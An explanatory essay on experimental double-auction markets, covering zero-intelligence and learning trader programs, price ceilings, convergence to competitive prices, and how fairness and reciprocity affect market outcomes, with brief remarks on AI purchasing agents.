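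The ban on losses therefore prevents bad trades and also makes bids contain some information about who should trade. Without it, every trader would draw from the same range of prices, so every pair would have a 50% chance of trading and a high bid would reveal nothing about the buyer's value. With the ban, buyer 10 bids 5 on average, while buyer 3 averages 1.50.

The margins between traders' offers and their reservation prices are just as important. If all traders offered their full reservation price, buyers 3 and 10 would each trade with seller 2 whenever the computer drew the pair. ZI-C traders don't seek profit, but they aren't accommodating either, because a ZI-C buyer offers on average only half of what the unit is worth to her.

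### Which rules raise efficiency?

In *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient* (1997), Gode and Sunder looked for the rules behind the result. They identified three ways to lose surplus. Traders can trade at a loss, fail to agree on worthwhile trades, or, if they are extra-marginal, displace those who should have traded. The ban on trading at a loss prevents the first. The other two depend on the rules of the auction, and Sunder later summarized how much each rule contributes.

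Repeated offers help traders reach agreement. If a buyer values a unit at 1, a seller's cost is 0, and each makes a single random offer between 0 and 1, they trade half the time, so expected efficiency is 50%. With enough rounds they are almost certain to agree, and displacement becomes the main problem.

Now suppose that one buyer values the only unit at 1 and a large crowd of other buyers values it at some smaller amount, β. If the seller chooses a buyer at random, the unit almost certainly goes to someone in the crowd, and if β is close to zero, so is efficiency. Two rules improve this considerably: the highest bid wins, and bidders must honour their bids. When a large crowd bids at random up to β, somebody will bid very close to β. The buyer who values the unit at 1 therefore wins if her own bid is above β, which has a probability of 1 − β. Expected efficiency is

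(1 − β) × 1 + β × β = 1 − β + β².

The lowest possible value is 75%, when β is one half. A crowd that values the unit at much less than half seldom wins it, and one that values it at nearly 1 wins often but wastes little. The rules therefore keep the expected loss small in both cases, although no trader weighs the probability of a mistake against its size.

Letting sellers make offers as well raises the minimum to 81%, according to Sunder. An extra-marginal buyer must now bid above the seller's offer as well as the best buyer's bid. Collecting several bids before choosing one also helps. If the unit goes to whoever bids first, and n extra-marginal buyers compete with the best buyer, an extra-marginal buyer gets it n times out of n + 1, as in a lottery. A call market collects bids before choosing and may be more efficient than a continuous auction, but it takes longer to find a price. Making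 offers public helps too, because traders with more to gain can outbid or undercut the others sooner.

These minimums apply to markets with unlimited numbers of extra-marginal traders. The design of the 1993 experiment made displacement less likely than it would be in many markets. In *Double Auction Dynamics* (2003), Gode and Sunder explain that when traders hold several units and must trade the most profitable one first, few extra-marginal units are on offer early in a period. When they kept total demand and supply the same but gave each trader only one unit, efficiency fell. The main result still holds, since the eight traders above have one unit each and reach 98%, but figures above 99% partly reflect how the units were distributed.

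### Price ceilings that should not matter

In human experiments, a price ceiling above the competitive price lowers prices while the market is still settling, though in theory it has no effect. Earlier experimenters suspected that traders changed their strategies because of the ceiling, with sellers opening with lower asks and buyers responding with lower bids.

Gode and Sunder tested price ceilings on zero-intelligence (ZI) traders, who cannot change their strategy. In a market with a competitive price of 46.5, a ceiling of 47 lowered the average price from 46.5 to 45.01. The market rejected every offer above 47, so it lost the high-priced trades that would have balanced the low-priced ones. In the simplest case, with one seller whose cost is 0 and one buyer whose value is 1, random offers produce an average price of 0.5 without a ceiling and half the ceiling with one.

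The programs reproduced five of the seven effects that earlier experimenters had found in people, including the shift of profits from sellers to buyers. They could not reproduce a lasting difference in bargaining ability between the two sides, because all the programs were identical. They also could not reproduce the brief jump in prices after a ceiling was removed, which requires traders to remember the ceiling.

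A small change in how the market handles forbidden offers can greatly affect efficiency. Gode and Sunder simulated a seller with a cost of 0 and two buyers who valued his unit at 1 and 0.4, so any price from 0.4 to 1 was competitive. Without a price ceiling, efficiency was about 91%. When the market set a ceiling of 0.4 and rejected higher bids, efficiency fell to about 55.5%, because 60% of the higher-value buyer's bids were rejected and none of the other buyer's were. When the market instead lowered excessive bids to 0.4, efficiency stayed at about 91%, even though the traders behaved exactly as they had when those bids were rejected.

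People don't necessarily bid at random just because they respond to a price ceiling much as random programs do. In a human market that has already settled, a new ceiling above the competitive price has no effect, which suggests that people eventually learn to adjust for it. Gode and Sunder therefore regard ZI traders as a better guide to the early stages of a market, when people know the rules but little about demand and supply.

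### What "structural rationality" claims

In their 1993 paper, Gode and Sunder mainly claimed that allocative efficiency in a double auction "derives largely from its structure, independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning". The ban on losses is enough to bring efficiency close to 100%. They also said the rules were important in moving prices towards equilibrium, but their evidence for this is weaker because prices scattered again every period.

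Sunder later used the term "structural rationality" for the idea that a market can allocate goods well even if none of its traders can work out a good allocation. He compares it to the colour of some birds' feathers, which comes from the arrangement of tiny fibres instead of from pigment. Crushing such a feather turns it dull brown or grey, although the material is still there. Sunder concludes that a weak pursuit of self-interest may be enough for efficiency. He does not offer ZI traders as a realistic model of people or as an argument against assuming that people maximise profits.

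How much the rules can achieve depends partly on whether the ban on losses is itself a rule or a trait of the traders. Gode and Sunder called the ban "market discipline", reasoning that traders who made losses would be unable to settle their accounts. Gjerstad and Shachat object that no one running a real exchange knows what a unit is worth to a buyer, so buyers must restrain themselves. Tubaro takes a position in between, arguing that avoiding every loss requires some rationality, though much less than maximising profit does.

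A firm that knows its reservation price could impose the ban on its AI agent by having a separate program block any offer beyond that price, much as the software did in the 104 human markets. The agent would then need no judgement of its own to avoid losses. But the block would not make the agent ask for a margin, and without margins, buyers 3 and 10 are equally likely to trade with seller 2.

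## Where do random traders fail to find the price?

In the eight-trader market, random traders who refuse losses trade at an average price of exactly 6, the competitive midpoint, but only because of the values and costs we gave them. Each buyer's value is as far from 6 as a matching seller's cost, but on the opposite side. Buyer 10 matches seller 2, buyer 8 matches seller 4, buyer 7 matches seller 5, and buyer 3 matches seller 9. If the highest permitted ask is 12, their offers are symmetric around 6 too. For example, buyer 10 is as likely to bid 4 as seller 2 is to ask for 8. Prices equally far above and below 6 are therefore equally likely, and they average out to 6.

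Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, argued that Gode and Sunder's experiment had benefited from a similar balance between supply and demand. When supply and demand are asymmetric, zero-intelligence traders' average price can be far from the competitive price, and Cliff and Bruten could predict the size of the gap before trading began. According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, they found that the two prices were close only when the supply and demand curves were about equally steep. *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) explains that in all five of Gode and Sunder's markets, the curves made the expected price of random trades equal to the competitive price.

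### A market where every error is too high

Suppose all four sellers have a cost of 5, while the buyers still have values of 10, 8, 7 and 3. Only three buyers would pay 5 or more, so competition among the four sellers should push the price down to 5. But a random buyer may pay anything up to her full value, and no seller will ask for less than 5, so prices can end up above 5 but never below it.

When buyer 10 trades with one of these sellers, the price averages 7.50, halfway between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. Buyer 8 pays 6.50 on average and buyer 7 pays 6. The overall average is 6.67, a third above the competitive price. Alpha is about 41 if the bid and the ask are equally likely to set the price. Efficiency is still 100%, because the right three buyers get units and all the sellers have the same cost. But the buyers get only half of the surplus of 10, while they would get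 all of it at the competitive price.

Smith's fourth market had the same shape, and his paid traders were all trading at the competitive price by the third period.

Random traders can also miss the competitive price when the supply and demand curves slope. In *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, Brewer, Huang and colleagues (2002) used a market where buyers' values fell from 140 in steps of 15 and sellers' costs rose from 30 in steps of 5. The competitive range was 55 to 60. Over 1,000 periods, random traders paid 67 on average. The last trade of each period averaged 52.6, so prices started too high and finished slightly too low.

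Othman (2008), in *Zero-Intelligence Agents in Prediction Markets*, found a mistake in Cliff and Bruten's mathematics. They had assumed that the distribution of trade prices is the overlap between the distribution of bids and the distribution of asks. In Othman's counterexample, this method predicts that 25% of trades happen at or below a price of 0.25, but more than ten million simulated trades put the figure at 20%. Othman's simulations fitted a different formula, in which A is the share of asks at or below a given price and B is the share of bids at or below it:

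share of trades at or below that price = A / (A + 1 − B).

In the counterexample, one seventh of asks are at or below 0.25 and four sevenths of bids are above it, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%.

Othman concluded that it is hard to predict where random traders' prices will end up, and so hard to accuse Gode and Sunder of choosing markets that were bound to succeed. But he accepted that average prices can be far from the competitive level. *A single-item continuous double auction game* (2012) accepts his correction and still gives an example with an average price of 0.438 and a competitive price of 0.52. The example with four identical sellers doesn't depend on the disputed mathematics, because when sellers refuse losses, the average price can be 5 only if every trade is at 5.

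### How little learning is enough?

Cliff and Bruten's remedy was a program called zero-intelligence plus, or ZIP. Each ZIP trader has a profit margin, which a seller adds to its cost and a buyer subtracts from its value to set its offer price. The trader adjusts this margin after each offer in the market, using what *Fools Rush In* (2019) describes as a decision tree. The adjustment depends on the price of the latest offer, whether it was a bid or an ask, and whether anyone accepted it.

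| Latest offer, at price q | Sellers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, accepted | Those asking q or less raise their margins | Those bidding q or more raise their margins; those bidding q or less lower them |
| Bid, accepted | Those asking q or less raise their margins; those asking q or more lower them | Those bidding q or more raise their margins |
| Ask, not accepted | Those asking q or more lower their margins | No change |
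| Bid, not accepted | No change | Those bidding q or less lower their margins |

Only traders who still have a unit to buy or sell lower their margins. The size of the change comes from a standard rule in machine learning, the Widrow-Hoff rule:

new price = old price + β × (target − old price).

The target is q with a small random nudge up or down, and β is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Part of the previous change also carries over, so a single odd offer has less effect.

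Suppose a seller with a cost of 5 is asking for 9, a margin of 80%, when a rival asks for 8 and finds no buyer. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a target of 8, and ignoring the carry-over, the seller lowers his price to 8.70, which cuts his margin to 74%. If he had been asking for 6 when a buyer accepted an ask of 8, he would have raised his price to 6.60, because he could apparently have got more.

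In the market with four identical sellers, one seller always has a unit left over. No buyer accepts his asks, so he keeps cutting his margin. When buyers see low asks succeed, they learn to bid less. The price falls towards 5, where the sellers' margins reach zero.

The only history a ZIP trader needs is its own margin and its latest adjustment, and it doesn't guess anyone else's value or cost. Cliff and Bruten found that groups of ZIP traders came significantly closer to human results than zero-intelligence traders did. *Time Matters* (2021) reports that markets of ZIP traders behaved like people in all of Smith's original designs, including the asymmetric ones. Cliff recalls in *ZIP60* that ZIP traders outperformed people in markets that mixed people with programs.

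Gjerstad and Dickhaut's traders make more use of the past, because they remember the offers that led up to a certain number of recent trades. A seller's belief that some buyer will accept an ask of a is

accepted offers at a or above / (accepted offers at a or above + rejected asks at a or below).

The reasoning is that a buyer who agreed to pay more than a would also have paid a, and buyers who rejected an ask lower than a would have rejected a too. The seller then multiplies the profit he would make at a by his belief about how likely a buyer is to accept a, and chooses the ask with the highest result.

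Suppose buyers have accepted asks of 8 and 7 and rejected asks of 9, 8 and 7, and a seller has accepted a bid of 6. The table shows what sellers 2 and 5 would expect to gain from each ask.

| Ask | Belief that it will succeed | Expected gain, seller 5 | Expected gain, seller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| 8 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Seller 5 asks for 7, while seller 2 asks for 6. Seller 2 concedes more because he has more to lose if he misses a trade, even though he cares only about his own profit. His lower ask also makes him likely to sell first, which helps efficiency.

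In practice, the program picks a random price near the best one. Gjerstad and Dickhaut found that without this randomness, the traders tried too few prices and the market was unstable. Their simulated markets that included it reached full efficiency after several periods, with prices at or near the competitive level. When supply or demand changed suddenly, prices adjusted within a few trades.

Gjerstad and Shachat compared a later version of this program with people and with ZI-C traders. The median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for ZI-C traders, 1.70 for people and 1.74 for the learning programs. The human figure leaves out the first five periods of each session, when prices were still settling, while the figure for the learning programs includes all fifteen. So the learning programs may have settled faster than people did.

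Gode and Sunder claimed a weaker kind of convergence, in which random traders' prices were almost as close to the competitive price as people's by the end of a period. Gjerstad and Shachat reply with the example of a wheat exchange where the first buyer pays $624, the next $371 and another $736, until the last buyer of the day pays $514, close to the competitive price. Few people would say that the price of wheat had converged if the same thing happened again the next day, as it does in this example.

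### Is refusing a loss a rule or a form of rationality?

Gjerstad and Shachat, whose paper was circulating by 2007, also object that treating the ban on losses as market discipline confuses two constraints. A market can reasonably stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but it has no reason to stop her from bringing more money than the unit is worth to her. If buyer 7 arrives with $20, she can afford to bid $15, and her only reason not to is her own interest.

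Buyers who want several units make the problem worse. If one unit is worth 10 to a buyer and another is worth 3, a total budget of 13 would let her bid 12 for the first. To prevent losses, the program has to keep each bid below the value of that unit. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that this rule is individual rationality, meaning that a trader never attempts a trade that would leave her worse off.

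On this reading, Gode and Sunder's comparison of ZI-U and ZI-C traders changed the traders' behaviour but kept the auction rules the same, so the jump in efficiency is evidence that behaviour matters.

Gjerstad and Shachat add that Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter proved a more general result in 1975. If traders keep making random proposals that would not leave them worse off, the market eventually reaches an allocation where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. This process allows resale, which Gode and Sunder's market did not. In the eight-trader market, resale could improve even the outcome in which all four units change hands and the surplus is only 8. Buyer 3 could sell her unit to seller 9 for, say, 6. He could then deliver that unit instead of one that costs him 9, which would raise the total surplus to 14.

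Othman agrees that nobody watching the market could tell a trader who can't make a loss from one who won't. When both the trader and the market are software, he writes, the distinction is immaterial. But he still thinks zero-intelligence traders are useful, because the requirement is so weak and people who learn or seek profit will generally satisfy it too. (There are exceptions, such as the two buyers in Kimbrough and Smyth's experiment who paid more than their units were worth.)

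This defence of the model seems fair, but it supports Sunder's later claim that a weak pursuit of self-interest may be enough, rather than the claim that the rules can replace rationality.

### The same traders under a slightly different rule

Gjerstad and Shachat go too far in the other direction when they conclude that individual rationality is both necessary and sufficient for an efficient outcome. In *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011) kept the same traders but changed Gode and Sunder's rule that each trade cancelled all other standing offers. Gode and Sunder had described this rule as a simplification, but it let everyone who hadn't yet traded make a new random offer.

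LiCalzi and colleagues simulated 200 ZI-C traders, each with one unit to buy or sell and a random value or cost. Efficiency averaged 91.0% when each trade cancelled the standing offers, but only 49.7% when offers stayed in place until someone accepted them. All 500 runs under the first rule were more efficient than any of the 500 under the second.

Under the second rule, each trader makes only one offer in the whole session. If seller 2 happens to ask for 11, he can't lower it and probably won't sell his unit, while sellers with higher costs trade. People don't have this problem in most double auctions, because they can improve their own offers.

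This result partly supports Gode and Sunder, because it shows how much the rules matter. LiCalzi and colleagues found that several milder rules were about as efficient as cancelling every offer after every trade. The best of these used a band of prices around the highest bid and lowest ask, and it also brought individual traders' profits closer to what they would have made at the competitive price.

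Learning can make up for the lack of a rule that cancels standing offers after each trade. In *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, LiCalzi and Pellizzari found that learning sharply increased efficiency when standing offers stayed in place, but slightly reduced it when trades cancelled them. A market can therefore be efficient if simple traders get many chances, or if traders with few chances make better use of them.

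### What happens when nobody leaves the market?

The range of random traders' prices narrows within a period because the traders with the most to gain tend to trade early and leave. Economists call this order of trading the Marshallian path, after Alfred Marshall.

Brewer and colleagues designed a market without this path. As soon as a buyer used a value or a seller used a cost, the computer passed it to another buyer or seller. It also passed on any value or cost that went unused for two minutes. Under these rules, someone in the eight-trader market would always have a value of 10 and someone would always have a cost of 2, so nothing would narrow the range of random traders' prices, and a price of 9 would be as possible after a thousand trades as at the start.

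Sixteen students took part in each of three experiments. Each experiment lasted two to three hours and wasn't divided into trading periods. The students earned money in proportion to their profits and didn't know that the computer was recycling values and costs. Brewer and colleagues also simulated more than a million random trades in each market. The table shows average prices in five of the markets, with standard deviations in brackets.

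| Market | Competitive range | People, first 100 trades | People, final trades | Random traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55–60 | 81.2 (9.2) | 63.4 (2.5) | 78.3 (26.0) |
| Third | 55–60 | 85.1 (7.4) | 75.9 (2.9) | 95.0 (40.7) |
| Fourth | 180–185 | 159.5 (12.9) | 172.5 (8.8) | 169.6 (31.0) |
| Fifth | 80–85 | 114.3 (9.9) | 104.2 (3.0) | 118.2 (40.6) |
| Sixth | 205–210 | 183.9 (15.7) | 197.4 (2.4) | 193.5 (31.9) |

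People's prices moved towards the competitive range and became much less scattered, while random traders' prices did neither, however long the simulation ran. Brewer and colleagues concluded that people do something besides refusing losses that helps prices converge, though they couldn't tell from the experiment what it was.

But people's prices did not reach the competitive range in any of the five markets. Brewer and colleagues suggest that this is because traders use profitable values and costs quickly, so those values and costs reappear more often. Counting each value and cost as many times as it appeared gives an adjusted competitive price, which was closer to where people's prices settled. The first and third markets had the same competitive range, but the highest values in the third were much higher, and people there ended up paying about 12 more.

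The adjusted price also came close to the random traders' average, which Brewer and colleagues found puzzling. In the first market, the adjusted price was 80 and the random traders' average was 78.3. Random trading therefore seems to get the general level of prices roughly right in these markets, even though individual prices vary widely.

Gode and Sunder can reply that they asked a different question. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that Gode and Sunder emphasized efficiency more than prices.

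Rasooly (2022), in *Competitive equilibrium and the double auction*, is more sceptical that people find competitive prices. The theory makes the odd prediction that some increases in buyers' values should not affect the price. If buyer 10's value rose to 100, for example, the competitive range in the eight-trader market would still be 5 to 7. Rasooly tested predictions like this in experiments and found that prices could be far from competitive when the distribution of values stayed constant. They were closer when traders left after trading and nobody replaced them. He concluded that the Marshallian path is crucial for reaching competitive prices.

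This seems to contradict Brewer and colleagues, who concluded that people don't need the path, but they mainly asked whether prices settle down, while Rasooly asked whether they settle at the competitive level. Both can be right if learning brings prices closer together and the departure of satisfied traders helps bring them to the competitive level. Similarly, Collins, James and colleagues found in *Attainment of Equilibrium* that letting the buyers with the highest values shop first helped prices reach the competitive level in posted-offer markets.

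Efficiency is therefore easier to get than convergence to the competitive price. Traders who refuse losses and have repeated chances to trade will realise most of the surplus, even if they never notice that they could have done better. Reliable convergence requires traders who respond to the gains they miss. A seller has to lower his price when he can't find a buyer and raise it when he sees others get more. ZIP traders do both, but an accommodating seller may only lower his price.

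## What happens to prices when traders give way or care about the other side?

Random traders ask for a margin only by chance. A trader who concedes everything asks for none, so a buyer bids her full value and a seller asks for exactly his cost. Revealing their limits like this would be giving in if they were haggling, but in a call market it is just honest bidding. The three efficient trades still happen at 6, so the eight traders lose nothing by conceding.

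In the pairing that realises a surplus of only 8, if each pair splits the difference, buyer 10 and seller 9 trade at 9.50, buyer 8 and seller 5 at 6.50, buyer 7 and seller 4 at 5.50, and buyer 3 and seller 2 at 2.50. Alpha is about 42, but the average price is exactly 6, so the market would look competitive to anyone who tracked only the average.

That is the worst possible pairing, but random pairing also does badly. If a computer draws random pairs until no worthwhile trade remains, and every pair that could gain makes a deal, the average surplus is about 11.2, or 80% of the maximum. All four units are traded 22% of the time. The same procedure realised 98% of the maximum when traders held out for random margins, because holding out prevented most of the bad matches.

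| Rules, if traders concede everything | Average surplus out of 14 | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Call market | 14 | 6 |
| Posted offers, with sellers pricing at cost | 12.75 | 2, 4, 5 and occasionally 9 |
| Random pairs, redrawn until no worthwhile trade remains | 11.2 | Anywhere between the two traders' limits |
| Random pairs, drawn once | 11 | Anywhere between the two traders' limits |

Posted offers lose some surplus because buyer 3 can afford the unit priced at 2 if she happens to shop first.

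In a continuous double auction, the result depends on the order in which traders arrive. Suppose the four buyers have each bid their full value and the market keeps every bid open. If the sellers arrive from lowest cost to highest, the seller with a cost of 2 takes the bid of 10, the seller with a cost of 4 takes 8, and the seller with a cost of 5 takes 7. The seller with a cost of 9 refuses the remaining bid of 3, so the total surplus is 14. If they arrive in the opposite order, the sellers with costs of 9, 5, 4 and 2 take the bids of 10, 8, 7 and 3 respectively, and the total surplus is 8.

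### When only the buyers concede

In both of these double auctions the buyers earn nothing, because each pays exactly what the unit is worth to her. Buyers do better in a call market with a single price. Suppose they still bid 10, 8, 7 and 3, but the sellers now try to get as much as they can. Seller 5 can ask for 7, which matches the bid of 7. This is the last matching pair, so everyone trades at 7. The sellers earn 10 of the 14 in surplus, and the buyers keep 4.

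Seller 5 can't push the price any higher. If he asks for 7.50, his ask exceeds buyer 7's bid, and the last matching pair becomes buyer 8 and seller 4. The price falls back to 6 and he sells nothing. Even if the sellers acted together, they could not earn more than 10 in total. At a price of 8 they would sell two units and earn at most 10, and at a price of 10 they would sell one unit and earn at most 8.

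Buyer 10 offered to pay 10 and still gains 3, because a price high enough to take that gain would drive buyer 7 away. She is protected because everyone pays the same price, not because the offers are collected together. In the call market that Martinelli and co-authors studied, traders pay what they bid, so these buyers would pay 10, 8 and 7 and gain nothing.

### How sympathy changes a deal

Sympathy gives traders another reason to give way. Suppose both put a weight w on the other's gain, and each knows the other's limit. At a price p, the buyer is willing to trade if

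(v − p) + w(p − c) ≥ 0, which means p ≤ (v − wc) / (1 − w).

The seller is willing if

(p − c) + w(v − p) ≥ 0, which means p ≥ (c − wv) / (1 − w).

These steps require w to be below 1. Subtracting the lowest acceptable price from the highest gives the width of the range in which both will trade:

(v − c) × (1 + w) / (1 − w).

Sympathy widens the range of prices a pair would accept, but it doesn't change which pairs are willing to trade, because the width is still negative when the buyer's value is below the seller's cost. The table shows the range for buyer 7 and seller 5.

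| Weight on the other's gain (w) | Lowest acceptable price | Highest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 4.50 | 7.50 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.8 | −3 | 15 |

With a weight of one half, the range is three times as wide as it is for selfish traders. At 0.8, the seller would pay the buyer up to 3 to take the unit. The midpoint is 6 in every row, so two equally sympathetic traders who split the difference would agree on the same price as two selfish ones. If only the buyer is sympathetic, with a weight of one half, the range runs from 5 to 9. Splitting the difference then gives a price of 7, at which she gains nothing.

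At w = 1, each trader values the deal at v − c whatever the price, so both want the trade to happen and neither cares how they divide the gain. If such traders knew everyone's limits, they could still find the efficient outcome. Buyer 10 and seller 2 would pair up first because their trade creates the most surplus, followed by buyer 8 and seller 4, then buyer 7 and seller 5. But when limits are private, traders have to learn about each other from their offers, and a trader who doesn't care about the price has no reason to offer one price over another.

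Weaker sympathy can also lead people into bad trades when limits are private. Suppose buyer 3 gives a seller's gain half the weight of her own and is considering paying 6 to seller 5. She would lose 3. If she thinks the unit costs him nothing, she will expect him to gain 6, count half of that, and be just willing to buy. He actually gains 1, so the trade reduces total surplus by 2.

Having a choice of sellers limits how much a sympathetic buyer overpays. Buyer 7, with the same weight, would pay seller 5 as much as 9 if he were the only seller. But if seller 4 offers a unit at 6, she would rather buy from him. She would gain 1 herself and count half of his gain of 2, for a total of 2, compared with 0 if she paid seller 5 a price of 9. As long as her weight w is below 1, she prefers a lower price to a higher one from the same seller.

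### When do markets hide what traders care about?

Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2011), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, worked out when traders who care about others would behave exactly like selfish ones. The condition is separability, meaning that a person's ranking of the things she might consume herself doesn't depend on what other people have or could afford. She can be delighted or envious when her neighbour gets a new car, as long as the car doesn't change whether she prefers apples or pears.

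Many kinds of concern for others satisfy this condition. In a formula from the economist Francis Edgeworth, for example, a person adds a weighted average of other people's satisfaction to her own. If she takes prices as given, her purchases don't change what anyone else consumes, so the part of her happiness that depends on others is fixed. She therefore spends her budget in the way that suits her best, as a selfish person would.

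Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that a market has exactly the same equilibria as a market of selfish people if everyone's preferences are separable and everyone prefers having more to having less. So competitive behaviour doesn't show that traders are selfish. The result doesn't hold if some traders would leave money unspent to avoid being richer than their neighbours.

The prices may be the same, but the outcome can be bad by the traders' own standards. In an example from Dufwenberg and colleagues, rich traders care about poor ones. Everybody would be happier if each rich trader gave a little to a poor one, but nobody makes such gifts in the market equilibrium. Allocative efficiency measures only the gains from trade, so it would not reflect this loss.

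The theorem assumes that people take prices as given, as supermarket shoppers do. It therefore has little bearing on one-to-one bargaining, where the two sides negotiate the price and every dollar one concedes goes to the other. It has other limits too. Heidhues and Riedel (2007), in *Do social preferences matter in competitive markets?*, found that people with social preferences typically stop behaving as if they were selfish when outcomes are uncertain. When there are public goods, which everyone shares, equilibrium outcomes also depend on how much people care about each other.

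### Fair-minded people in a bidding war

Traders who set prices themselves can also end up acting selfishly, for a different reason. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Fehr and Schmidt assume that some people dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are the ones who are behind. With two people, i and j, who earn x_i and x_j, person i's utility is

x_i − α × max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β × max(x_i − x_j, 0).

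Here α measures how much she minds being behind and β how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below 1 and no larger than α. In a bigger group, she compares herself with each of the others and averages the results.

The simplest test is the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, but one who minds being behind rejects any share below α / (1 + 2α), where α measures how much she minds. With an α of 1, she rejects anything less than a third. Even a selfish proposer therefore has to be fairly generous to avoid rejection.

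Suppose nine people make offers to one responder, who can take only the best one. Fehr and Schmidt prove that at least two of the nine will offer the whole sum, no matter how much the players care about fairness. For example, say the sum is $10 and eight proposers are offering $9. The ninth hates inequality, with an α of 4 and a β of 0.6. If she loses, she gets nothing while the responder gets $9 and the winner gets $1, and her utility is −4.44. If she offers slightly more and wins, she gets almost $1 and no rival is ahead of her, so her utility is about −3.09. She can't prevent the inequality by offering less, so she is better off winning.

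*Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991) ran both the ultimatum game and the market game in all four cities. In the ultimatum games, with stakes of about $10, 70% of final-period offers gave the responder between 40% and 50% of the money, and only 3% gave less than 20%. Responders still rejected a substantial number of offers, and both offers and rejections varied between countries. In the market games, which had nine proposers, the responder was getting practically everything after five or six periods in every country. The same populations that shared fairly evenly in the ultimatum game therefore produced extremely uneven outcomes in the market game.

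Competition among responders has a similar effect, according to a smaller experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière that Fehr and Schmidt describe. One proposer offered a share of 50 French francs to five responders, and a random draw picked one of those who accepted. By the fifth and last period, 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero, and the average offer had dropped to 15%. A responder who rejects an unfair offer achieves nothing if somebody else accepts it. Fehr and Schmidt estimate from ultimatum games that about 30% of people don't mind having less than others. At that rate, a group of five has an 83% chance of including at least one such person.

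Korth and Napel (2009) point out that Gode and Sunder's random programs also come close to the competitive outcome in double auctions, so it is hard to tell whether people in these auctions stop caring about fairness or whether the rules produce that outcome even when people still care. The games Roth and colleagues used are easier to interpret because proposers chose their own offers and the rules allowed them to offer half.

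In Fehr and Schmidt's argument, competition makes fairness irrelevant only if none of the competitors can punish the person on the other side by destroying some of the surplus. Suppose the winning proposer could withdraw her offer after the responder accepted it, leaving everyone with nothing. If she hated inequality, she might cancel a very uneven deal, so the responder might choose a less generous offer that was more likely to survive. Shoppers can rarely punish sellers this way, but workers who feel underpaid can punish their employers by putting in less effort.

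### When a seller can repay a good price

*Does Fairness Prevent Market Clearing?* (Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl, 1993) describes an experimental market in which buyers called out prices and any seller could accept. After a sale, the seller chose the quality of the good. Buyers offered prices well above the competitive level because they expected good quality in return, and on average they got it. Prices had still not fallen to the competitive level after twelve periods. We can think of the buyers as firms, the price as a wage and the quality as a worker's effort, which the firm can't write into an enforceable contract.

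There were at least three possible explanations for the high prices: buyers might have been generous, sellers might have refused low prices, or buyers might have gained from paying more because sellers provided better quality in return. Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1998), in *Gift exchange and reciprocity in competitive experimental markets*, separated the third explanation from the other two by having the same people trade in two markets, one where sellers chose the quality after the sale and one where the experimenters fixed it.

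The experiment had four sessions, with 27 buyers and 40 sellers in total. Each seller could sell one unit per period, and some always went without a buyer. Trading was anonymous, so buyers could not reward a particular seller later. When sellers chose the quality, a buyer earned (126 − p) × q, where p was the price and q was the quality, from 0.1 to 1. The seller earned p − 30 minus the cost of quality, which rose from 0 at the lowest quality to 18 at the highest. Selfish sellers would always choose a quality of 0.1, and competition would push the price down to 30.

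| | Sellers choose quality | Quality fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 30 | 210 |
| Average price | 74 | 215 |
| Trades at the competitive price | 4 of 213 | 53 of 211 |
| Sellers' average share of the gap between buyers' and sellers' limits | 46% | 14% |

The same buyers paid generously when sellers could repay them but pushed prices down hard when quality was fixed. Generosity and sellers' refusals may explain why sellers still got a 14% share with fixed quality, but they can't easily explain the much larger share sellers got when they could repay buyers.

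Most sellers did give better quality in return for high prices, but all ten sales at prices from 30 to 39 led to the lowest quality. On average, quality rose with the price. The sellers therefore acted selfishly towards buyers who paid little and sympathetically towards buyers who paid a lot, rather than as if they put a fixed weight w on the buyer's gain.

A buyer who pays 30 and gets a quality of 0.1 earns 9.60, and the seller earns nothing. If she pays 74 and gets 0.3, she earns 15.60 and the seller earns 42. Buyers averaged more than 16 per period in three of the four sessions, but only 8.37 in the other. High prices mostly raised buyers' earnings, and they also increased the total gains, so a price far from the competitive level was not a sign of inefficiency. The sellers who couldn't find a buyer lost out, even though they would gladly have sold for less than the going price. Fehr and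 colleagues see this as support for the theory that some workers are unemployed because firms pay fair wages to encourage effort.

### Which kinds of accommodation can the rules absorb?

A single-price call market absorbs concessions within traders' limits, but not offers beyond them. If buyer 3 bids 8 out of kindness, above her value of 3, she displaces buyer 7. The price rises to 6.50, buyer 3 loses 3.50, and the surplus falls from 14 to 10. Blocking bids above a buyer's value would prevent this.

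In a continuous double auction, a buyer gives up little by accepting the lowest ask once several sellers have undercut each other. But if she announces the most she would pay, she loses the protection of that competition. Under posted offers, buyers don't announce their limits, but if they accept every price up to their value, they can't bring prices down by refusing high asks, as Smith's buyers did.

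Sympathy for the other side has little effect on prices when traders on both sides have several potential partners and the deal specifies all the terms. It matters more when one side can change the quality after agreeing on a price. An AI agent that buys consulting work or software may face this problem, and always paying the lowest acceptable price could then hurt its principal.

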